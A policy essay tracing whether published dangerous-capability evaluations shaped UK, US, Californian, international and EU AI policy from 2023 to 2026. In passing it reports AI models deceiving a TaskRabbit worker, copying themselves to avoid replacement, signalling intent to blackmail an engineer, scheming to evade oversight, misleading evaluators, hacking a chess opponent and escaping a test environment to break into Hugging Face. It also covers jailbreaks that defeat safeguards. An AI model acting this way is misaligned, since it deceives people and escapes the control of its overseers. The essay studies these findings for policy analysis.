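# Have published findings of dangerous AI capabilities changed policy and caution?

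## What counts as influence, and the first published test results, 2023 to 2024

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The tester might ask the model how to grow a pathogen, or give it a practice network and check whether it can break in. Most of these tests focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and cover cyberattacks, AI systems acting beyond human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

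Developers publish many of the results themselves in system cards, documents that accompany new models and report their tests and safeguards. Governments publish some too, including through Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a prominent tester called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Independent testing groups and academics publish others on their own websites or in papers. The results are published in the hope that governments and companies will act on them.

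*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out that hope in detail and distinguished a model's ability to cause extreme harm from its propensity to do so. A capability test might check whether a model can write a lie good enough to fool a stranger. A conduct test examines propensity, such as whether the model lies to its own users when nobody asked it to, or resists shutdown. Some of the first published findings about capability came from tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could spread and sustain itself without human help, and in doing so used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. OpenAI also tested whether the model could help with cyber operations and with buying certain chemicals.

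Publication may also inform people who want the capability. Shevlane and colleagues warned that results showing a new offensive technology could encourage investment in weapons programmes, and that rival developers might cut corners on safety if they learned from a result that they were falling behind. Given these risks, the case for publishing needs evidence of benefits, and the main potential benefit is influence on policy.

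### Citation, changed text, changed decision

The weakest form of influence is a citation of a finding, in a speech or in a footnote to an official paper. Citations are easy to verify but prove little, since officials can look for support after they have made up their minds. A changed text is a document whose wording changed because of the finding. The best evidence for that comes from successive drafts, when drafters add a clause after the test result is published and cite the result. A changed decision means that someone with power acted differently because of the finding, by vetoing a bill, delaying a release or restricting who could use a model. Some developers have committed in advance to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards or hold a model back. If a result crosses a threshold and the developer then acts, the action is unusually easy to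 attribute to the result, because the developer set the rule beforehand.

Timing is mostly useful for ruling out influence, since a finding published after a law cannot have shaped it through publication. A finding published earlier might have shaped the law, but so might lobbying, an election, commercial pressure, a real attack in the news, or what officials already believed. Anyone claiming influence has to show that it is a better explanation than these, and the records needed to show this for changed decisions are often private.

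A finding of little or no risk can also influence policy, because a legislator may take it as a reason not to pursue a bill. But it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a test sets only a lower bound on a model's ability, since the model may have capabilities that the testers failed to draw out. The paper also concludes that evaluations should not be the main basis for policy, because waiting for a test to reveal the problem may mean acting too late. That risk is one side of the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence.

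Even an alarming result needs a comparison, because policy should usually be based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines already allow. A private briefing to officials may change more minds than any system card, but it is not a publication, so its effects don't count as the influence of published findings.

### UK AISI's results of May 2024

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), published on 20 May 2024, contains the first technical results from a government institute. It is a good worked example because its methods and much of what happened next are on record. The report covers five language models that major companies had already released to the public, identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

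For chemistry and biology, the institute put more than 600 private, expert-written questions to the models. Some were written as if by a novice who had misunderstood something, which the model had to notice to answer well, and others as if by an expert in a hurry. Human specialists with PhDs or relevant work experience answered questions from the same set, with web search and up to an hour for each. Most of the models did about as well as the specialists, though Yellow gave partial answers more often and Green was marginally weaker. Purple beat the human baseline at proposing experimental approaches in advanced biology. Some models invented function names when asked to write code for laboratory robots. The human baseline was small, with two experts answering the basic biology questions and eleven dividing a subset of the advanced ones among themselves. An AI grader marked the models' answers,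 and its judgments of which answers were partial matched those of human graders less well than the human graders' judgments matched each other. The questions also tested knowledge rather than the ability to make anything in a laboratory.

The cyber tests used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text. Of these, 83 were public challenges written for high-school students, 12 were for university students, and 10 were written privately by the institute's experts so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university challenges, they sometimes reverse engineered a file but made no progress on the other types of problem.

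In the agent tests, models attempted software tasks unaided. Purple and Blue completed between 20 and 40 percent of the tasks that would take a human expert under an hour, and none of those that would take more than four hours. On the longer tasks, they made sensible plans but then failed to check their work.

The jailbreak results were the worst. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, and the institute tried simple ones on four of the five models. This is closer to a conduct test, since it measures whether the model refuses. Without a jailbreak, most models rarely complied with harmful requests, though Green complied with up to 28 percent of the institute's private set. With a jailbreak and five attempts per question, every model complied at least once on almost every question. The jailbreaks did not much reduce accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects,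 so the harmful answers were probably no less accurate than usual.

The institute did not explain the colours in its post, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that it declined to say which models it had tested. Anonymity let it publish an embarrassing number like Green's without a public dispute with the companies, whose goodwill it needed for access to unreleased models. It also sent each developer detailed findings on its own model. But customers, regulators and legislators could not act on the finding that Green was easy to misuse, and nobody outside could repeat the test on the same model or check later whether its maker had fixed the problem. Even the number of models is unclear, as UK AISI later referred to its published results on four models. The institute has since named the model in at least some tests, including cyber results for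 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 published in 2026.

Three days before the results appeared, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, had published a critique of this approach, *Safety first?* (2024). Based partly on conversations with dozens of people in the field, it argued that companies can train a model to pass a known test, and that a small change to a product can override the safety features of the version evaluators saw. The researchers doubted that safety is a property of a model, since so much depends on where and how people use it. Their sharpest complaint was that UK AISI had too little power. Citing press reports, they wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to give it the early access it asked for, and they noted that it could not block a release whatever it found. They wanted a law that would give it the power to require early access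 and to block releases.

The government's account was more positive. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published with the results, the institute's chair described "real engagement" from leading companies on testing before release. The institute had tested one frontier model before deployment, and the chair promised to share more later. Both accounts could be true, since companies can engage with the institute without giving it access to their models, but only the Ada Lovelace Institute's account includes a number.

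### Where the results went

The institute released its findings just before the AI summit in Seoul that week, which suggests it wanted ministers and officials to notice them. According to the UK government, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a research survey commissioned by 30 countries, was presented at the summit. It found no substantial evidence yet that AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks in a way that would favour attackers. That fits UK AISI's cyber results, but the report came out on 17 May, before those results were published, so it could not have cited them. The results could have informed the report privately, because the institute ran its tests in April and also supplied the report's secretariat, but nothing on record shows that they did.

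The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), appeared in January 2025, late enough to take account of the results. Its reference list includes the institute's February 2024 paper on how it conducts evaluations, which is about method rather than findings. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a research overview from October 2024, does explicitly cite the May results, but this was a citation by researchers and changed no policy.

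British policy changed even less. The progress report that announced the results also warned that premature or overly broad regulation could damage innovation, and noted that the UK had introduced no new AI legislation. Ministers had already accepted that a credible regime would eventually need a law. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged this on 17 May, so the concession cannot have been a response to findings published on 20 May. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the proposed Frontier AI Bill would make evaluation mandatory, but as of early 2026 Parliament had passed no such law.

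UK AISI, meanwhile, now publishes much more than it did. In December 2025 it released the Frontier AI Trends Report, which summarizes about two years of testing. The government says the report is not meant to make policy recommendations. The 2026 paper on governance credits the institute with more transparency than any voluntary regime, but still counts its lack of compulsory powers as a serious failure.

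There is little public evidence that the May 2024 results changed anything. If they did, it was most likely inside the companies that received the detailed findings, where a developer could have patched a weakness without telling anyone why.

### The private briefings of 2023 and Executive Order 14110

Test results that were private at first are a stronger early candidate for having changed a decision. In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box into the White House complex. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had supplied the recipe. Anthropic had asked Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, to look for dangerous knowledge in its models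 and had left him free to brief the government. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, a podcast on the same story, presents the visit as a stunt that alarmed officials and alerted them to the danger.

*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), given to a Senate forum that December, is a more sober public summary of the tests behind the box. Casagrande's team wrote several dozen questions covering every step towards a biological weapon and asked each at least ten times, because a model's answers vary. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. Versions simulating the models of several months or a year earlier did significantly worse, which led him to expect trouble from the next generation.

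A chemist who blogs as Chemjobber quoted the Bloomberg story at length in *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024), and objected that synthetic DNA in a tube is a long way from a virus and that university libraries are probably a richer source for a would-be attacker. This is an argument about marginal risk, and Casagrande had conceded much of it. His question set could not show that a chatbot was better than a search engine. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, made that comparison in a small trial with Gryphon's help. Teams with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but the scientific side of their plans was not significantly different.

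President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted how much of it concerned biology, including sections on capability assessments and on what developers must report to the government, and provisions on screening orders for synthetic DNA. These provisions closely match the contents of Casagrande's box, and the timing is consistent with influence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators that summer, in testimony reported by Fox News, that the officials his company had briefed all found the results "disquieting". By then an outline of the findings was public, so the effects of the briefings and of publication are somewhat hard to separate.

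White House officials from that time have not drawn the connection themselves, at least where they have explained the policy. Biden's homeland security adviser, Sherwood-Randall (2024), gave a speech on AI and bioterrorism the following May and presented the order as part of the response, but she cited no test of any model. Her examples were a Japanese cult's attacks in the 1990s and the laboratory synthesis of horsepox virus in 2017, a reminder that worry about synthetic biology predates chatbots. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser who now advises Anthropic, recalled the order's long section on biology in an interview that AlterNet reported, also without crediting the briefings.

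A rival explanation is that RAND shaped the order. In a 2024 letter to RAND, Ted Cruz, the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the rules on testing and reporting. He added that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. The letter is partisan and says a good deal about censorship, but RAND's chief executive had himself said that RAND helped with the drafting. The two explanations are hard to separate. RAND was running its trial with Casagrande's team, and its chief executive sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, so test results could have reached the text through RAND as easily as through the black box.

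The briefings probably added to the concern that led to the biological provisions, but no draft or statement by a drafter shows that they changed the wording or the decision to sign. If they did, a private demonstration was mainly responsible.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but one part of its approach survived for a time. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a later order, 14292, kept the link between federal funding and DNA screening and called for an updated framework by August 2025. A year after that deadline, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the administration had delayed replacing key Biden directives and that at times nobody at the White House had worked solely on biosecurity.

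## California's vetoed bill and the law that followed, 2024 to 2025

Executive Order 14110 could last only as long as the president supported it. In February 2024, while the order was still in force, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the largest AI models by law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill from the same senator. Developers had published much more worrying test results in the meantime, so comparing the two bills is a good way to see whether such results can influence legislation. The comparison is imperfect because the federal government and the contents of the bill had also changed.

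### The evidence for SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill would have barred release if the risk was unreasonable.

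When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill in June 2024, the most advanced models had used only about a tenth of that computing power. The committee's staff argued for the bill mostly with statements by prominent people. They began with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, then cited principles from a 2017 conference, the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, and the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. None of their ten footnotes cites the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation, although OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 had been public for more than a year and UK AISI's first results for a month. They wrote that it was "Possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and gave no source.

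This was a reasonable way to argue for a bill about models that nobody had built yet, but it made it easy for opponents to call the harms hypothetical, as they did in August. On 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that argues for judging openly available models by their marginal risk. She also objected that the bill depended on standardised tests that did not exist.

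Wiener replied four days later with a public defence of the bill, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He cited the GPT-4 system card only to show that OpenAI itself had identified CBRN weapons as a potential threat. To show how capable the models had become, he relied on Bloomberg's story, published nine days earlier, about the private tests of 2023. The findings of those tests had first been presented in a private briefing at the White House. Wiener quoted an expert who had tested a model and said such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year.

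Lofgren and Wiener were partly arguing about different things. She asked for evidence of harm, which no test of a model could have provided, and he offered evidence of capability. His reply doesn't seem to have changed her mind. On the day of the veto, she praised Newsom and said that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

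Opponents of the bill also cited research. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), co-signed by seven other trade and policy groups, called the harms "entirely theoretical". It cited an academic study which concluded that models like ChatGPT cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so pose no existential threat. That conclusion has little bearing on the bill, since a model that cannot acquire new skills could still help someone build a weapon using the abilities it already has.

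The legislature passed the bill anyway, by 32 to 1 in the Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly, according to *In Support of SB 1047* by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Newsom was then the person left to persuade.

### OpenAI's o1 and the veto

In September 2024, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, OpenAI released the first models in its o1 series and rated their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk "medium", up from "low" for its earlier model GPT-4o. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the Center for AI Safety interpreted the new rating as meaning that models could now meaningfully help experts create CBRN weapons. The center had an interest in the bill, which its lobbying arm co-sponsored. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, argued that the rating made a law like SB 1047 more urgent. He had already backed the bill in August, in *California's AI safety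 bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), so the rating did not change his position.

The rating did not delay the release. According to the system card (OpenAI, 2024), the company could deploy a model if its risk was "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI, the developer with the most relevant new finding, also opposed SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it argued that national security risks such as CBRN weapons were more a matter for the federal government than for a state.

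Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings, and lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He did not mention o1 or any test in the long passages of his message that the Assembly committee later reproduced.

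The finding was relevant and timely, but it apparently changed nothing. It may have been too weak, since it was only weeks old, came from the developer, and concerned help for experts, who are few and already know a great deal. The other possible reason is that evidence was not the main obstacle. No test result could have answered Newsom's complaint about regulating models by size, and he was also under commercial pressure. The Center for AI Safety noted that major donors to Newsom with financial interests in AI companies, including Reid Hoffman and Ron Conway, celebrated the veto, although that doesn't show that they caused it.

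### What the Working Group took from system cards

Newsom then asked three scholars to supply the evidence he had found missing: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group was not limited to supporters of SB 1047. Li had publicly opposed the bill, and Bengio had written his August article partly to disagree with her.

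Their final report came out on 17 June 2025. In section 1.4, on what had changed since the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, relied heavily on the developers' own documents. They reported these findings:

- OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test.
- According to the system card for o3 and o4-mini, several biology tests showed that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The company expected its models to cross that threshold soon.
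- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could help users access biological knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and source nuclear-grade uranium. Anthropic had added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought that a revision within months might make serious attacks at least ten times cheaper in money or other resources.

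The important change since o1 was that concern shifted from models helping experts to models helping novices, because many more people might attempt an attack if they didn't need training first. But the evidence for this is indirect. The virology result, like UK AISI's biology results of 2024, measures knowledge rather than laboratory skill, and the warnings about o3 and Gemini are developers' forecasts about their own next models. The researchers also noted that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a test may underestimate the harm a model could do.

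They still called the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control "inconclusive", and advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk. Faced with the evidence dilemma, they recommended rules that would generate more evidence, such as requirements to publish test results and report incidents. Uncertainty is a good reason for rules of that kind, but a ban on releasing dangerous models needs much stronger evidence of danger.

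New findings also clearly changed the report's text. The final version covers system cards from April and May 2025 and states that the evidence had grown since the draft published that March. The findings had less effect on the recommendations, because they strengthened a case for transparency that the draft had already made.

### From the report to SB 53

SB 53 started as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency rules in July 2025, after the final report. The Senate almost certainly passed the smaller bill, by 37 to 0, before that report came out. The committee's record gives no date for the vote, but Senate bills had to leave the Senate by early June. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the findings won over legislators. Senators had also passed SB 1047 with a single vote against, so there was little opposition for new evidence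 to overcome.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the expanded bill that July, and its staff used far more research than they had a year earlier. Most of the tests they footnoted in their account of the risks were conduct tests. In one, a model due for replacement copied itself to the location meant for its successor. In another, models losing at chess sometimes tried to hack their opponent. The staff also described Anthropic's experiment in which Claude Opus 4 learned that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They first wrote that the model blackmailed the engineer, but by September had corrected this to say that it "indicated an intent" to do so.

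The staff's evidence on weapons was older. For biology, they cited a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also explained how to make them and named DNA companies that might not screen orders. As the staff described it, the exercise did not measure marginal risk. For chemical weapons, they cited a 2022 experiment with a drug-design system rather than a chatbot. They left out the comparison between o3 and virologists, probably the most striking capability result in the Working Group's report.

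The committee's staff did draw on capability findings in the part of their analysis that explains the committee's amendments. They quoted the Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 documents, by way of the Working Group's report, and pointed out that both companies had described danger in terms of thresholds. The bill at that point covered developers' testing procedures and safeguards but not their thresholds. "Recognizing this", the staff wrote, Wiener had agreed to an amendment requiring developers to publish their capability thresholds, report whether a model had reached one, and explain what they did about it.

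This is the best evidence that published findings changed the text of the law, since the staff quoted the findings as their reason and the new clauses followed. But the staff mostly used the findings as examples of how developers report risk, and drew no conclusion about how dangerous Gemini or o3 was. They also called thresholds "ubiquitous" among developers, so someone might well have proposed the same amendment without these two results.

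The conduct tests may also have influenced the law. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, except during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Whoever wrote that exception must have known about such tests, but the July analysis doesn't connect the exception to any particular one.

Opposition to the bill then led to more changes in its text than the findings had. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (September 2025) lists many cuts that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the bill after the July amendments with the version that went to Newsom.

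| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes its capability thresholds | Required | Required |
| Model reaches a threshold for the first time | Developer reports it to the Attorney General | No report required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue above which the full rules apply | $100 million | $500 million |
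| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summary to a state agency |

Legislators kept the requirement to disclose thresholds. It seems more likely that they kept it because it was easy to accept than because it was valuable, since the largest developers were already publishing thresholds voluntarily. Legislators removed the duty to report when a model crossed a threshold. With that duty, the state would have learned promptly when a model became dangerous by its developer's own standard.

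After the legislature passed the bill, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, quoted section 1.4 on the growing evidence about CBRN weapons and the "concerning capability jumps" in companies' own reporting. The bill's wording was already settled, so the citation was meant to persuade Governor Newsom to sign it.

### Why Newsom signed

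Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The evidence that test findings influenced him is indirect. He had asked for evidence, his own experts took some of it from system cards, and the bill adopted many of their recommendations. The findings probably made it easier for him to sign without seeming to contradict his veto, but there are at least three other explanations for why he signed.

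The best explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 is that SB 53 required much less of developers. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and required developers to be able to shut models down and to undergo outside audits. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its full rules for companies with high revenue. He accepted that in 2025, so the size of the burden probably mattered more to him than the bill's scope.

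Anthropic's support is a weaker explanation. It put a leading Californian developer on Newsom's side, but, as Aaronson noted, Anthropic had already said in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed both bills.

Federal inaction probably mattered more than system cards. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, and he pointed to federal work on national security risks from AI. A year later, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 and Congress had still passed no law on frontier models. System cards had played no part in meeting the condition Newsom described.

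The findings may have contributed to his decision, but a lighter bill and an absent federal government could explain it without them.

### Disclosure without verification

Even if the findings helped to produce SB 53, the law may not make anyone much more cautious. It doesn't set a threshold or specify what a developer must do when a model reaches one. A company could choose a high threshold, test its own model, and publish a summary showing that the model was below it.

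Some of the sharpest critics of this approach had worked on the bill. In July the committee's staff compared unaudited disclosure to letting students grade their own exams, and wrote that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification". Bommasani and colleagues had also warned that transparency is not enough, because developers can disclose only what they know and may not fully understand their models' risks. Legislators removed the audits anyway. The maximum penalty is also small for companies subject to the full rules, at no more than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue per violation.

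A practical argument against the audits was that few qualified auditors existed. The July amendments had tried to address this by delaying the requirement until 2030. Disclosure also has some value without audits. Outside researchers can test a released model against its developer's published thresholds, and the law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. These checks depend on someone outside the company having enough access and expertise to notice a problem.

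Other states have since passed similar laws. When the committee's staff compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, they did not mention any test finding as a reason for the New York bill. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028. California had dropped its audit requirement, and it is unclear whether test findings influenced Illinois's decision to include one.

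## The International AI Safety Report and the EU Code of Practice, 2025 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report gathers evidence for about 30 governments, much as California's Working Group did for the state's governor. Officials in those governments are unlikely to read many system cards themselves. The report's first full edition came out in January 2025, while the European Union was drafting detailed rules for developers of frontier models. Those rules are therefore a good place to look for signs that published findings influence policy through expert surveys.

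### How the Report is written

Governments set up the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, but they don't write it. The January 2025 edition is the work of 96 experts, and its independent researchers, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the text. Thirty countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The EU's member came from the European AI Office, which now enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. UK AISI and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

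The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* surveys published research, including developers' system cards, and describes where experts disagree. It makes no policy recommendations, because its purpose is to give governments a shared account of the science. That would be much harder if it also recommended regulations, since both the US and China nominated panel members in 2025. The US is not among the countries listed in the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

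This makes the Report's influence harder to trace than the California Working Group's. Nobody can compare the Report's recommendations with a law, so the evidence has to come from citations, changes between drafts, and the people involved.

### What the editions found

On biology, the January 2025 edition relied heavily on OpenAI's own tests of o1, the model whose "medium" risk rating came out while Newsom was considering SB 1047. Evaluators rated o1's plans for producing biological weapons above those of experts with PhDs 72 percent of the time. It answered 80 percent of questions about releasing such a weapon correctly, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4o, which was four months older. The report cautioned that OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, that the model often left out crucial safety steps, and that nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a model's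 help. It concluded that the real-world effect was unclear, but that large-scale risks from the next models were becoming harder to rule out.

The cyber findings were also mixed. On one set of tasks, o1 detected 79 percent of software vulnerabilities and GPT-4o detected 21 percent. On another set, models working without guidance solved no task that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. The International AI Safety Report called the risk "growing but currently limited".

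The evidence on loss of control was the weakest. An outside group commissioned by OpenAI found that o1 was capable of simple "scheming", which means pursuing a goal by evading oversight. The International AI Safety Report described broad consensus that existing models could not escape human control, and wide disagreement about the next several years.

The first of two updates between editions, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), followed in October 2025. It reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in adding safeguards to new models as a precaution. It also described experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and misled the evaluators. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), covered safeguards and warned that it was often uncertain how well they prevented harm.

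The 2026 edition, published that February, reported more direct evidence on biology. In a study by Anthropic, people using models without safeguards did substantially better than people using only the internet on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had mostly found little or no effect, though with small samples and older models. Bengio and colleagues still wanted larger studies before treating the result as confirmed. Their evidence is also less independent than readers might assume from the long reference list. They mark sources from AI companies with an asterisk, including Anthropic's study and OpenAI's o1 results.

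On cyber, the new edition of the International AI Safety Report now found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in real attacks, but no reports of a model carrying out a whole attack on its own. The second finding was soon out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face by themselves, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The report's overall conclusion on loss of control stayed the same, but it expressed less confidence in the tests behind that conclusion, because models had become better at telling tests from real use.

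### The evidence dilemma

The Report's schedule illustrates the evidence dilemma. Work on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results for o3 that were far better than any earlier model's on several difficult tests, and Bengio added a note that AI had advanced since the risk assessments were written. A government that waits for a careful survey will be working from old evidence, but one that acts sooner may adopt rules that are useless or even harmful, and hard to remove.

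Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can perpetuate the ignorance it is meant to guard against. Developers control access to their models and decide what to disclose, so much of the evidence that a cautious legislator wants may not appear until a law requires it. They compare this to the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose starting with laws that produce evidence, for example by requiring documentation and giving outside researchers access. Casper also helped write the International Report.

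Like the Working Group's case for transparency, this supports disclosure rules much better than bans.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, is among those who would rather wait, and it published an article titled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". Their best argument is that the tests are unreliable, and Bengio and colleagues provide plenty of evidence for it, although they take no side. They write that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". One AI system placed in the top 3 percent in a hacking competition for high-school students but failed every challenge in a professional one, so a legislator could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two results. Models may also have seen test questions in training, which inflates their scores. Researchers have also questioned whether red-teaming,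 in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, gives reproducible results.

Technical measures written into law can become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer when answering a question, and the threshold doesn't count that extra computation.

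But unreliable tests can also miss dangers. Their unreliability is therefore a good reason to keep particular tests or scores out of law, but not to drop the idea of requiring tests, since developers would then have less incentive to improve them.

### What the Code requires

The EU mostly took this middle course. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk and reduce the risks, but leaves most details to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The safety and security chapter of their final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), came out on 10 July 2025. Developers may sign the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act.

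The chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case, which CSET lists as CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. They must consider what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, so the Code calls for both tests of behaviour and evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

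According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, the assessment comes before each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. The developer identifies the risks, tests the model, and compares the results with a risk level it chose in advance. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process until the risk is acceptable. The developer must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

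Developers record all this in two documents, the Framework and the Model Report, and send both to the AI Office. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the Framework to the safety policies that developers already publish, and the Model Report to their system cards. Developers also have to report serious incidents, in some cases within two days.

This is stricter than California's SB 53, although both let each developer set its own threshold. The Code also requires less public disclosure than SB 53, since signatories have to publish only summaries of the two documents, and only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. The Code could therefore give regulators many more test results without adding much to the published findings.

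### What the law had already settled

Most of the risks the Code lists had been identified before the most worrying findings were published. Recital 110, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, already named lower barriers to CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control. Article 55 required developers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, when GPT-4's system card was one of the few relevant findings that had been published. The recital attributes its concerns to "international approaches". They resemble those in the Bletchley summit declaration of November 2023, which singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity.

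Three drafts of the Code preceded the final text. The first, in November 2024, included the four risks that are now compulsory, along with large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The third, in March 2025, reduced the compulsory list to the present four. The results that California's Working Group relied on, including o3's score against virologists and Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4, came out over the next two months. The final text, in July, had the same compulsory list as the March draft.

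The January 2025 Report does not easily explain the shorter list either. The Report treated biased outputs as a well-established harm and loss of control as a hypothetical one, yet the Code's drafters made discrimination an optional risk to assess and kept loss of control on the list. They seem to have given more weight to how bad a harm could be than to how good the evidence for it was.

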